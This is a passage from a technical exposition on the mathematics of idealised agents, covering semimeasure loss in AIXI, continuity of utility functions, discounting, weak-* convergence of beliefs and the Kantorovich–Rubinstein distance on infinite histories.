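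The consistency condition excludes environments that respond to what the agent would do later. Suppose the first observation is 0 if the policy is "always choose 0" and 1 if the policy is "choose 0 once, then 1 forever". Both policies extend "choose 0 once, then stop", and the environment assigns that shared start a single distribution, which cannot match both observations. Environments of this kind appear in Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism represents them with sets of measures, which have a different consistency condition.

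### Semimeasures

Solomonoff induction is a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It mixes the predictions of all programs of a certain kind and usually gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these programs eventually stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner, uses an interactive version of the mixture as its beliefs about the environment.

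The mixture's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For every finite history h and action a, we know only that ν(h) is at least the sum of ν(hao) over all observations o. A function with this property is called a chronological semimeasure, and the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) uses a similar definition for a predictor that receives inputs and predicts bits. There, inputs leave the value unchanged, as actions do here, and probability can be lost only at the predicted bits.

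*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions, 1 and 2. Each action gives a reward equal to its number, but action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The t-th reward has weight 2⁻ᵗ, counting from t = 1. The policy that always chooses action 1 has value 1. Under the policy that always chooses action 2, the t-th reward arrives with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the value is 2(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

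Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure with total probability 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure on finite and infinite histories together. Under this measure, the loss at a finite history is the probability that the interaction ends there. If the agent always chooses action 2, the interaction ends after exactly n rewards with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. These probabilities add up to 1, so the infinite histories have probability 0. We can also turn each finite history into an infinite one by adding a special symbol that repeats forever once it appears. With finite alphabets, the compactness argument then applies as before. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a completion of this kind.

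Taken literally, the loss is the agent's probability of death. The agent then needs a utility for every finite history as well as every infinite one. The usual formula for AIXI gives a finite history the rewards collected so far. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that death under this formula is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0, so the zero point of the reward scale matters. If we subtract 3 from every reward in the example, always choosing action 1 is worth −2 and always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that may kill it. With ordinary probability measures, the subtraction would lower both values by 3 and leave the preference unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death when rewards are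 non-negative and seeks it when they are negative, provided that some action has non-zero value.

Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the loss as ignorance about how the history continues. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, the set of all probability measures on infinite histories that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does, so the loss at a finite history may go to any of its continuations. The agent needs utilities only for infinite histories, and the maximin rule gives each interrupted history the utility of its worst continuation. In the example, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always choosing action 2 has value 4/3.

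A third option is Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the one-step probabilities so that they add up to 1. The agent then ignores the risk altogether. The three treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment of the loss | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Both values after subtracting 3 from every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with the rewards so far | 1 | 2/3 | −2 and −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 and −5/3 |
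| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 and −1 |

Shifting the rewards reverses the agent's preference only under the death reading. When rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the worst continuation has zero reward, so the death and ignorance readings give the same value.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that AIXI's semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. That seems a good reason not to interpret the loss as death, since it arises from programs that stop making predictions. But they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If programs can approximate both the semimeasure and a continuous, non-negative utility from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative. The death reading, however,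 can express preferences that the ignorance reading cannot, such as regarding death as worse than every possible continuation.

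## Utility functions over infinite histories

A utility function assigns a number to every infinite history. The usual choice is discounted reward, but an agent could also care about its average reward over all time, or only whether a disaster ever happens. In each case, utility depends only on the agent's own actions and observations. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) calls this perhaps its most philosophically questionable assumption, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

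### Measurable, semicontinuous and continuous utilities

A utility function has an expected value if it is bounded and measurable. Measurable means that for every number c, the histories with utility at least c form a Borel event. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines reinforcement-learning objectives in this generality. Without a bound, the expectation can be infinite. For example, if observations are fair coin flips and the utility is 2ⁿ⁺¹ when the first 1 appears at step n, each step adds 1 to the expectation.

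We need upper semicontinuity to guarantee that a best history or a best policy exists, since measurability isn't enough. A utility u is upper semicontinuous if, for every history h and every ε > 0, all histories close enough to h have utility at most u(h) + ε. Along a convergent sequence of histories, utility can jump up at the limit but not down. Such a utility attains a maximum. By compactness, any sequence of histories whose utilities approach the least upper bound has a convergent subsequence, and since utility can't jump down at the limit, the limit attains the bound. Lower semicontinuity instead requires that all histories close enough to h have utility at least u(h) − ε, and it guarantees a minimum.

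A bounded, upper semicontinuous utility u also has a best policy in any given environment. Let uₙ(h) be the least upper bound of u over all histories that share h's first n steps. The expectation of uₙ depends on the policy's instructions after only finitely many finite histories, so it is continuous in the policy. As n grows, uₙ decreases to u, and its expectation decreases to the expected utility. The limit of a decreasing sequence of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous, so expected utility attains a maximum on the compact space of policies. The pointwise infimum of upper semicontinuous functions is also upper semicontinuous, so some policy maximizes the worst-case expected utility over a fixed set of environments.

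In program verification, the infinite histories are runs of a program. In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) call a function on runs "safe" if, whenever its value on a run is below some c, a finite part of the run proves this. They show that a real-valued function is safe exactly when it is upper semicontinuous. If a utility function is safe, the hypothesis "utility is at least c" is, in Schulte and Juhl's terms, refutable with certainty for every c.

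A continuous utility function u is both upper and lower semicontinuous. Wyeth and Hutter state continuity as the condition that, for every history h, the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share h's first n steps both converge to u(h) as n grows. Because the space of histories is compact, u is also uniformly continuous. This means that for every ε > 0 there is a single horizon H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps differ in utility by at most ε. Boker and colleagues call every function with this property "discounting", even if it isn't a weighted sum.

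Continuity also makes expected utility vary continuously with beliefs. Suppose an agent is certain that it will observe a single 1, at step n, and otherwise only 0s. As n grows, this belief converges, in the weak-* sense, to certainty that no 1 ever appears. A utility function that equals 1 if a 1 ever appears and 0 otherwise is discontinuous, and its expectation is 1 for every n but 0 under the limiting belief.

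### How smooth discounted utility is

Let the reward rₜ lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the history through step t. If two histories agree on exactly their first t steps, their rewards at steps 0 to t − 1 are equal, and later rewards differ by at most 1. Their normalised discounted utilities therefore differ by at most

(1 − γ)(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + …) = γᵗ,

which is exactly the distance between the histories. Discounted utility thus has Lipschitz constant 1, so the expected utilities under two beliefs differ by at most their Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. No smaller constant works in the running example, where the reward equals the observation. If one history has only 0s from step t onwards and the other only 1s, the difference is exactly γᵗ.

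This bound depends on using the same γ in the distance and in the utility. Yang and colleagues and Boker and colleagues both use a distance with base 1/2. In general, for a base β smaller than γ, two histories at distance βᵗ can differ in utility by

γᵗ = (βᵗ)^(ln γ / ln β).

The exponent is below 1, so the utility is Hölder continuous, a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. For γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the exponent is about 0.15. Two histories that agree for 20 steps are then about a millionth apart, yet their utilities can differ by 0.12. If β is larger than γ, the utility is Lipschitz continuous with constant at most 1.

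### Utilities that are not continuous

A utility that is 1 if disaster never happens and 0 otherwise is upper semicontinuous, because the histories without a disaster form a closed set. A best policy therefore exists in every environment, but a credal set may have no worst belief. Suppose the nth belief puts probability 1 − 1/n on a disaster at step n and the rest on no disaster at all. Its expected utility is 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows. But the beliefs converge to certainty that disaster never happens, so the smallest credal set that contains them all has no member with expected utility 0.

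The utility "a 1 ever appears" is lower semicontinuous instead, and here the maximising player may lack an optimal strategy. *Blackwell Games* describes a game in which two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose "stop" or "continue" until at least one stops. Player I wins if exactly one player stops, and player II wins if both stop at once or neither ever does. Player I's winning histories form an open set. If player I stops with a small probability ε in each round, the chance of winning is at least 1 − ε against any opponent. But no strategy guarantees player I a win, because player II could stop in the same round as player I, and if player I never stops, player II can win by never stopping either. Player II does have an optimal strategy.

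Average reward is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. After any finite history, the remaining rewards could all be 0 or all be 1, so histories with averages 0 and 1 lie arbitrarily close to every history. The limiting average may also not exist. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, so the running average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. The Bayesian forecaster with a fixed coin bias failed on this same pattern.

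One remedy is to use the limit inferior of the running average, the lowest value that the average keeps approaching, which here is 1/3. This is a measurable function of the history, so its expectation exists. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that there may be no strategy that attains the best expected value, although for every ε > 0 some strategy comes within ε of it.

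### The waiting game

Suppose an agent can stop at any step n ≥ 1 for a utility of 1 − 1/n, and receives 0 if it never stops. The least upper bound is 1, but no policy attains it, because stopping one step later always gives more. Wyeth and Hutter use this game to show why their theorem on optimal policies requires a continuous utility function.

The space of policies is compact, so the policies "stop at step n" have a limit, "never stop". Their utilities converge to 1, but the limit has utility 0, so the utility function is not upper semicontinuous. If never stopping had utility 1, the utility function would be continuous and never stopping would be best. Hutter considers an agent with a known lifespan of m steps in a nearly identical game. Its best plan is to wait until step m. As m grows, these plans converge to waiting forever, which yields no reward.

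Multiplying the payoff by γⁿ removes the jump, since γⁿ(1 − 1/n) tends to 0. This product is also the discounted utility of an agent that receives no reward before step n and a reward of 1 − 1/n at every step from then on. Moving from step n to step n + 1 multiplies the discounted payoff by γn²/(n² − 1), for n ≥ 2, so waiting another step increases it only while n² is below 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the best policy stops at step 4, with a discounted payoff of about 0.492.

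### Objections to discounting

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 per year, a reward a thousand years from now counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same reward today. For an agent whose choices affect future generations, it is hard to see why the date alone should matter so much. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) gives climate policy as an example where discount rates are contested, because cutting emissions is costly now and its benefits come later.

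Hutter objects that an agent with γ = 0.95 can't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and that any such horizon is too short for some task. Even in bandit problems, the Bayes-optimal policy for a fixed γ can get stuck with an inferior option forever.

A weighted sum of rewards over an infinite history has to give some steps more weight than others, though the weights need not be geometric. Equal positive weights have an infinite total, while average reward gives each individual step weight zero. An agent that maximises its long-run average could therefore accept a million years of zero reward without lowering that average.

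Any non-negative weights that add up to 1 give a continuous utility, because the total weight after step t tends to 0 as t grows. Hutter studies the weights 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), where t counts steps from 0. The weight remaining from step t onwards is 1/(t + 1), and half of it falls on the next t + 1 steps, so the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. Because each step keeps the same weight as time passes, the agent doesn't change how it trades off two future rewards. If it instead restarted these non-geometric weights at every step, its plans could become inconsistent.

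Averaging the normalised geometric weights (1 − γ)γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 gives these weights. Neyman reports that the economists Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier recommend declining discount rates derived from a similar average over uncertain rates. The distant future counts for more than under geometric discounting, but the agent isn't patient at the start. Half of the total weight falls on step 0, and 99% falls on the first 99 steps, compared with the first 459 steps for γ = 0.99. This utility is continuous but not Hölder continuous in the history distance, because the total weight from step t onward, 1/(t + 1), shrinks more slowly than any decaying geometric sequence.

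An agent's utility function can also be upper semicontinuous without being continuous. If the agent cares only that disaster never happens, a disaster in a million years is as bad as one tomorrow, and a best policy still exists in every known environment. Optimal choice over an infinite future therefore doesn't require discounting. The problem arises when the environment is unknown. Suppose one of two levers is safe and the other causes a disaster with probability p > 0 at each press. Pressing the safe lever forever has utility 1, while pressing the other forever has expected utility 0, however small p is. Yet if p is much smaller than 1/N, N trial presses of each lever will probably reveal no difference.

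Yang and colleagues call an objective PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. In 2022, they showed that infinite-horizon objectives in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", are not PAC-learnable. Their later paper proves that every continuous objective is PAC-learnable when there are finitely many states and actions. Given ε, they find a horizon H such that nothing after step H can change the objective's value by more than ε. They replace everything after H with a fixed continuation, treat each history up to H as a state, and apply an existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards.

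The theorem lets the agent return to its starting state while it gathers samples, so we can conclude little from it about irreversible mistakes outside a simulator. There is also a learnable objective that isn't continuous, so continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Still, the lever example shows that continuity is useful for more than simplifying a proof. If the agent instead receives 1 at each step until a disaster and 0 afterwards, choosing the wrong lever reduces discounted utility by at most p/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, this is at most 0.01, so the difference that the trials miss has little effect on utility.

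### The limit of patience

Infra-Bayesian learnability, like classical learnability, concerns the limit as γ approaches 1. The first N steps have total weight 1 − γᴺ, which tends to zero, so no fixed initial period matters in the limit. This addresses the worry that the theory permanently neglects the far future, but it does not settle how large γ should be for a real agent.

The discounted utilities for different γ are each continuous, but not uniformly across the whole family. Take two histories that agree for t steps, after which one has only rewards of 0 and the other only rewards of 1. Their utilities differ by γᵗ, which tends to 1 as γ approaches 1, however large t is. No single horizon therefore works for every γ. To leave at most ε of the total weight, we need ln ε / ln γ steps, rounded up, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the ε-effective horizon.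 The best stopping time in the waiting game grows too, though more slowly:

| γ | Steps until at most 1% of the weight remains | Best stopping step | Value of stopping then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 4 | 0.492 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 10 or 11 | 0.814 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 32 | 0.938 |

The Lipschitz constant does not reflect this problem, because it stays at 1 while the distance changes with γ. As γ approaches 1, the distance between any two different histories approaches 1. Under a fixed distance with base β, the change appears in the Hölder exponent ln γ / ln β, which tends to 0. By a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, the discounted utility of a history with bounded rewards converges as γ approaches 1 exactly when its average reward exists, and the two limits are then equal. Where the limit exists, the continuous discounted utilities therefore converge to average reward, which is continuous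 nowhere.

In the waiting game, the best policies converge to never stopping as γ approaches 1, but never stopping has value 0 for every γ. Learnability avoids this problem because it allows a different policy for each γ and doesn't require the limit of those policies to perform well. We can also accept a nearly optimal policy. Stopping at step 100 has value at least 0.98 for every γ from 0.9999 upwards, although no single stopping time is best for all of them.

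Neyman proves a more general result for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. For all weights that never increase over time, the value of the game is uniformly continuous in the weights, and nearly optimal strategies can also vary uniformly continuously with them. So the value of a game can change in a controlled way as players become more patient, even though the utilities of individual histories don't change in this way. The strategies may have to depend on the whole history, even when a player who knew the weights exactly would need only the current state and the time. The result also requires finitely many states, and an environment that can depend on its entire history may have infinitely many.

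## Weak-* convergence and measures as functionals

A belief determines the expected value of every continuous utility function, and we can recover the belief if we know all of these expected values. We can therefore define and compare beliefs through expectations alone.

### The Riesz–Markov theorem

Let X be a compact metric space, such as the space of infinite histories, and let C(X) be the set of continuous real-valued functions on X. A linear functional L on C(X) assigns a number L(f) to each function f in C(X), with L(af + bg) = aL(f) + bL(g) for all f and g in C(X) and all numbers a and b. It is continuous if there is a constant K such that, for every f, |L(f)| is at most K times the largest value of |f|.

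A finite signed measure is the difference between two finite measures, so it can give some events negative mass. The Riesz–Markov theorem states that the continuous linear functionals on C(X) are exactly the finite signed measures. For each such functional L, there is exactly one finite signed measure m with

L(f) = ∫ f dm for every f in C(X),

and every finite signed measure defines a continuous linear functional in this way. The lecture notes *CV of probability measures* state the version for beliefs, in which m is a probability measure. This is the case exactly when L(1) = 1 and L(f) ≥ 0 for every f ≥ 0.

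We cannot find the measure of every event by applying L to its indicator function, because most indicator functions are discontinuous. Kent and Mercer (2016), in *On Radon Measure*, sketch the usual solution for a positive functional, one with L(f) ≥ 0 for every f ≥ 0. They first define the measure of an open set U as the least upper bound of L(f) over continuous functions f that lie between 0 and 1 and vanish outside some compact subset of U.

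The proof is shorter on infinite histories because the indicator function of a cylinder set is continuous. Let L be a positive linear functional with L(1) = 1. We assign to each cylinder set the value of L at its indicator function. Each such indicator function is the sum of the indicator functions of the cylinder set's one-step extensions, so the assignment is consistent and extends to exactly one probability measure. Expectations under this measure agree with L for every function that depends on only finitely many steps. Any continuous f is uniformly continuous, so for every ε > 0 some function of this kind is within ε of f everywhere. Replacing f with that function changes L(f) and the expectation of f by at most ε each, so the two are equal. To cover signed measures, Kent and Mercer write each continuous linear functional as the difference of two positive ones.

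The theorem lets us treat a belief as a rule for taking expectations. We can think of L(f) as the fair price of a bet that pays f(h) if the history is h. Any list of prices that is linear, gives non-negative bets non-negative prices and prices a certain payoff of 1 at 1 comes from exactly one belief. Linearity concerns only finite sums, but the resulting measure is countably additive, again because of compactness. If the first observation can be any whole number, the space of histories is not compact, and some positive linear functionals on the bounded continuous functions correspond to measures that are only finitely additive.

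A credal set also gives a rule for expectations, but the rule is not linear. In the running example, let f be the first observation. The worst-case expectations of f and 1 − f are both 0.4, so they add to 0.8, whereas under any single probability measure the two expectations would add to 1. Infradistributions still represent beliefs as functionals, but require concavity instead of linearity.

### What it means for beliefs to converge

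A sequence of probability measures μₙ converges to μ in the weak-* sense if ∫ f dμₙ converges to ∫ f dμ for every continuous function f. If f is the payoff of a bet, this means that the bet's expected payoff converges. For example, the point mass at a history hₙ converges to the point mass at h exactly when hₙ converges to h. Several metrics induce the weak-* topology, including the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance.

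Probabilists usually call this weak convergence, and infra-Bayesian texts often speak of the weak topology. Functional analysts would call the same topology weak-*, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In functional analysis, a sequence of signed measures converges weakly only if every linear functional that is continuous in the total variation norm converges along it. These functionals include the probability of each Borel event. The earlier beliefs, the nth of which is certain of a single 1 at step n, converge weak-* but not weakly in this sense, because the probability that a 1 ever appears is 1 under each belief but 0 under their weak-* limit.

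On histories over finite alphabets, weak-* convergence means exactly that the probability of every cylinder set converges to its probability under μ. One direction is immediate, because the indicator function of a cylinder set is continuous. For the other, take a continuous f and ε > 0. By uniform continuity there is a horizon H and a function g, constant on each cylinder set of length H, that differs from f by at most ε everywhere. The expectation of g is a finite weighted sum of probabilities of cylinder sets, so ∫ g dμₙ converges to ∫ g dμ. Since

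|∫ f dμₙ − ∫ f dμ| ≤ 2ε + |∫ g dμₙ − ∫ g dμ|,

the left side is below 3ε once n is large enough. This works for every ε, so ∫ f dμₙ converges to ∫ f dμ.

It follows that the space of beliefs is compact. There are only countably many cylinder sets, so from any sequence of beliefs we can choose a subsequence along which the probability of the first cylinder set converges, then a further subsequence for the second, and so on. Along the diagonal subsequence, the probability of every cylinder set converges. The limiting probabilities are consistent, so they define a measure. Every closed credal set is therefore also compact, so it contains a worst-case belief for any continuous utility.

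With infinitely many possible observations, a sequence of beliefs can lose probability in the limit. For example, if the nth belief assigns probability 1 to the first observation being the number n, the probability of every cylinder set of length 1 or more tends to 0, so the limits don't add up to 1. *The space of invariant measures for countable Markov shifts* (2019) distinguishes convergence on cylinders, which allows this loss, from weak-* convergence, which doesn't. *Escape of entropy for countable Markov shifts* (2019) explains that the two coincide when no probability is lost.

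The choice of topology on the histories also matters. *Notes on "Convergence of Probability Measures"* gives an example with continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, where two functions are close if they are close at all times at once. The nth function has a spike of height 1 at time 1/n and is zero from time 2/n onwards. At any finite list of times, the functions are eventually zero. But each function is at distance 1 from the zero function, so the measure that puts probability 1 on the nth function doesn't converge weak-* to the measure that puts probability 1 on the zero function.

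### Events whose probabilities converge

The portmanteau theorem describes what happens to the probability of an event A when μₙ converges weak-* to μ:

- If A is open, the limit inferior of μₙ(A) is at least μ(A).
- If A is closed, the limit superior of μₙ(A) is at most μ(A).
- If the boundary of A has probability 0 under μ, then μₙ(A) converges to μ(A).

The boundary of A consists of the histories that have both members and non-members of A arbitrarily close to them.

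For infinite histories, the first statement follows from convergence on cylinder sets. An open set A is the union of an increasing sequence of clopen sets A₁, A₂, A₃, …, where Aₖ contains the histories whose first k steps guarantee membership in A. For each k, μₙ(A) is at least μₙ(Aₖ), which converges to μ(Aₖ) as n grows. As k grows, μ(Aₖ) increases to μ(A). Taking complements gives the statement for closed sets. The third statement follows from applying the first to the interior of A and the second to its closure, since these two sets have the same probability under μ when the boundary of A has probability 0.

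A history lies on the boundary of A exactly when no finite part of it settles whether A occurs. The third statement therefore covers the events that, under the limiting belief, the agent will almost surely verify or refute in finite time. The boundary of "a 1 ever appears" is the set of histories with no 1. This set has probability 0 under every belief in the running example, so the event's probability converges whenever the limit is one of those beliefs. If the limiting belief assigns probability 1 to every observation being 0, the boundary has probability 1, and the event can have probability 1 under every belief in the sequence but 0 under the limit.

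The boundary of the event "1 appears infinitely often" is the entire space, because no finite history determines whether the event occurs. The theorem therefore gives no useful information about this event, whatever the limiting belief is. The same is true of every event that depends only on the long-run frequency of 1s, except those that always or never occur.

### Total variation and endless coin flips

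The total variation distance between two measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any Borel event, including events that no agent could ever settle.

Suppose one coin has bias 0.5 and another has bias 0.5 + ε, and we flip each forever. By the strong law of large numbers, the event "the frequency of 1s converges to 0.5" has probability 1 for the first coin and 0 for the second. The total variation distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, for every positive ε. Two measures with such an event are mutually singular. Yet a cylinder set with k ones among its n observations has probability (0.5 + ε)ᵏ(0.5 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ under the second coin, which converges to 2⁻ⁿ as ε tends to 0. So the beliefs converge weak-* to the fair coin without getting any closer in total variation. For ε = 0.01, the distance grows with the number of flips we consider:

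| Flips | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | about 0.08 |
| 10,000 | about 0.68 |
| 100,000 | about 0.998 |
| all | 1 |

Shizuo Kakutani's theorem covers independent flips whose biases change over time. Let the chances of a 1 at step t be pₜ and qₜ, all strictly between 0 and 1. The two measures are mutually singular if the sum over all t of

1 − √(pₜqₜ) − √((1 − pₜ)(1 − qₜ))

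is infinite. If the sum is finite, they give probability 0 to the same events and their distance is below 1. When pₜ = 0.5 and qₜ = 0.5 + εₜ for a small εₜ, each term is about εₜ²/2. With εₜ = 0.1/√(t + 1), the sum is infinite, so the distance is 1 even though both sequences have a long-run frequency of 0.5. With εₜ = 0.1/(t + 1), the sum is finite. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012), in *Classical Subjective Expected Utility*, use a later criterion by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev, which replaces these terms with conditional ones and so also applies to dependent observations.

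Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider a Bayesian with finitely many models, each of which gives every finite history positive probability. They prove that the posterior almost surely concentrates on the true model exactly when that model is mutually singular with all the others. Total variation thus measures how well unlimited data could tell two beliefs apart. It also matters for the merging of opinions, where two agents' forecasts converge as evidence accumulates. But it is a poor guide to how much two beliefs differ in expected utility. If the reward equals the observation, the expected discounted utilities of the two coins differ by exactly ε for every γ.

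Total variation also makes the space of beliefs non-compact, as Kent and Mercer note for a metric that is twice this distance. Any two beliefs that are certain of different histories are at distance 1 from each other, so a sequence of beliefs, each certain of a different history, has no convergent subsequence.

### The case for the weak topology

In 2020, Appel and Kosoy argued that the weak topology, which is the weak-* topology of this section, suits agents whose hypotheses are never exactly true. We can break the argument into these steps:

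1. The true environment doesn't exactly match any of the agent's hypotheses.
2. The best the agent can hope for is a hypothesis that predicts accurately for a long time and then goes wrong. A better hypothesis goes wrong later.
3. A sequence of hypotheses that go wrong later and later should count as approaching the truth.
4. Such a sequence always converges weak-*, because each cylinder set depends on finitely many steps. It can stay at total variation distance 1 from the truth forever.

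They also appealed to the better compactness and duality of the weak topology, and compared its disregard for late errors to time discounting.

The claim that total variation requires a "perfect match" is a little too strong. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, and the nth hypothesis agrees with it for n flips and then uses the bias 0.5 + 0.1/(t + 1) at flip t. This hypothesis is wrong at every later flip, but by Kakutani's theorem its distance to the truth is below 1, and the distance tends to 0 as n grows. Hypotheses can therefore converge in total variation despite errors that fade quickly enough. Coins of constant bias do have to match perfectly, though, and there's no reason to expect a limited agent's errors to fade.

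The third step depends on what the agent values. For an agent that cares only that disaster never happens, a hypothesis that fails to predict a disaster is not a good approximation, however late the disaster comes. The comparison with discounting is therefore a premise of the argument, and given it, the conclusion follows almost by definition, because the weak-* topology is the coarsest one in which the expectation of every continuous utility varies continuously with the belief.

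### Hypotheses about the long run

The difficulty is worse for sets of measures. Consider the hypothesis "the long-run frequency of 1s is 0.5", which is the set of all measures that give this event probability 1. For any measure μ, let μₙ follow μ for the first n observations and fair coin flips after that. Every μₙ belongs to the set, and μₙ converges weak-* to μ. The weak-* closure of the set therefore contains every measure, so a credal set can't distinguish this hypothesis from complete ignorance. In total variation, however, the original set is closed.

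Taking the closure does not change the guaranteed utility of an agent with discounted utility. If the reward equals the observation, the original set contains environments that produce arbitrarily many zeros before the fair flips begin, so the agent's guarantee was already 0. With the same reward, taking the closure lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0 for an agent that cares about average reward.

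A more patient agent has the same problem. In each environment in the original set, expected discounted utility tends to 0.5 as γ approaches 1, but for each fixed γ the worst case over the set is 0. The agent needs a hypothesis that also specifies how quickly the frequency settles. For example, a hypothesis could require the expected number of 1s in the first n steps to be at least n/2 − √n, for every n. Each of these conditions sets a lower bound on the expectation of a continuous function, so the set of environments that satisfy them all is closed. The limit of its worst-case discounted utility as γ approaches 1 is at least 0.5.

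Weak-* limits can also change a long-run frequency when the beliefs are stationary, meaning that dropping the first observation leaves their probabilities unchanged. If we pick a coin of bias 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability and flip it forever, the long-run frequency of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, each with probability 1/2. If we also pick again with a small probability δ before each later flip, the long-run frequency is 0.5 with probability 1 for any positive δ. As δ tends to 0, the probability of a second pick within any fixed number of flips also tends to 0, so these beliefs converge weak-* to the belief with a single pick.

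The beliefs with repeated picks are ergodic, that is, not mixtures of two different stationary measures, but their limit is such a mixture. *Abstract Theory of Bogoliubov Linearizations with Application to Nonlinear Thermodynamic Formalism* (2026) proves that ergodic measures are weak-* dense among the stationary ones. Every weak-* neighbourhood of a stationary belief without one definite long-run frequency therefore also contains beliefs that have one.

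The d-bar distance, due to Donald Ornstein, treats the long run differently. It is the smallest probability, over all stationary joint distributions of two stationary processes, that the processes differ at a given step. Coins of bias 0.5 and 0.5 + ε are therefore close, at distance ε, but the beliefs with one pick and with repeated picks are at least 0.1 apart. *On d-bar-approachability, entropy density and ℬ-free shifts* (2021) notes that convergence in this distance implies weak-* convergence and that limits in it of ergodic measures are ergodic.

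When the reward equals the observation, the expected average rewards of two stationary processes differ by at most their d-bar distance. This makes d-bar a natural choice for an agent that cares about averages, but the space of stationary processes is not compact under it. As δ tends to 0, no subsequence of the beliefs with repeated picks converges in d-bar, because the limit would have to be the belief with a single pick. The distance applies only to stationary processes, which excludes most interactions in which an agent is still learning.

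## The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between beliefs

Weak-* convergence specifies which sequences of beliefs converge, but it does not measure how far apart two beliefs are. Total variation does, but it does not account for how near the possible outcomes are to one another. *A Prelude on the Wasserstein Metric* (Tay, 2024) illustrates this with three uniform distributions on the real line, each on an interval of length 10⁻⁸. The second interval begins where the first ends, and the third begins 500 units from the start of the first. In total variation, the second and third distributions are both at distance 1 from the first, the largest possible value. Their Kantorovich–Rubinstein distances from the first are 10⁻⁸ and 500, respectively.

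### Two definitions and why they agree

Let μ and ν be probability measures on a compact space with distance d. A function f has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if f(h) and f(k) never differ by more than d(h, k). The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance D(μ, ν) is the largest value of ∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν over all such functions.

The other definition treats μ as a pile of sand to be rearranged into the shape of ν. A transport plan describes how the sand moves. It is a joint distribution of two points h and k, with h distributed as μ and k as ν. D(μ, ν) is the lowest expected distance d(h, k) under any plan. Schmitzer (2017), in *Optimal Transport for Data Analysis*, uses weak-* compactness to show that some plan attains this minimum. The distance is also known as the Wasserstein metric or the earth mover's distance. Tay notes that Leonid Vaserstein was not the first to define it and credits Leonid Kantorovich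 and Gennadii Rubinstein.

One half of the equality has a short proof. For any plan and any f with Lipschitz constant 1, ∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν is the expected value of f(h) − f(k) under the plan, which is at most the expected value of d(h, k). The supremum of the difference over all such f is therefore at most the infimum of the expected distance over all plans.

Schmitzer illustrates the dual problem with a carrier that takes bread from bakeries to cafés. It charges α(x) per unit at bakery x and β(y) per unit at café y, and the two charges together never exceed the transport cost from x to y. By Kantorovich's duality theorem, the carrier's highest possible income equals the lowest transport cost. When the cost is a distance d, one function can replace the two charges. Given α, the highest permitted charge at y is the minimum over x of d(x, y) − α(x), which is 1-Lipschitz in y. Given this β, the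 highest permitted charge at x is −β(x). With f = −β, the carrier's income is ∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν.

### The formula on the history tree

For infinite histories, let TVₙ be the total variation distance between μ and ν when we consider only the first n steps. Then

D(μ, ν) = (1 − γ)(TV₁ + γTV₂ + γ²TV₃ + …).

The weights add up to 1, so the distance is a discounted average of the disagreements over finite horizons.

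The derivation of the formula starts with two histories that agree on exactly their first t steps. They differ within the first n steps if and only if n > t, and the weights (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹ for those n add up to γᵗ, the distance between the histories. The expected distance under a plan is therefore the weighted sum, over n, of the probability that its two histories differ within the first n steps. For any event A about those steps, μ(A) − ν(A) is at most the probability that the first history lies in A and the second doesn't, which is at most the probability that they differ within those steps. The probability that they differ is therefore at least TVₙ, so the expected distance under every plan is at least the right-hand side of the formula.

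We still need a plan that reaches this bound for all n at once. Völlering (2016), in *On maximal agreement couplings*, calls it a maximal agreement coupling. We can build one by working backwards from a horizon N:

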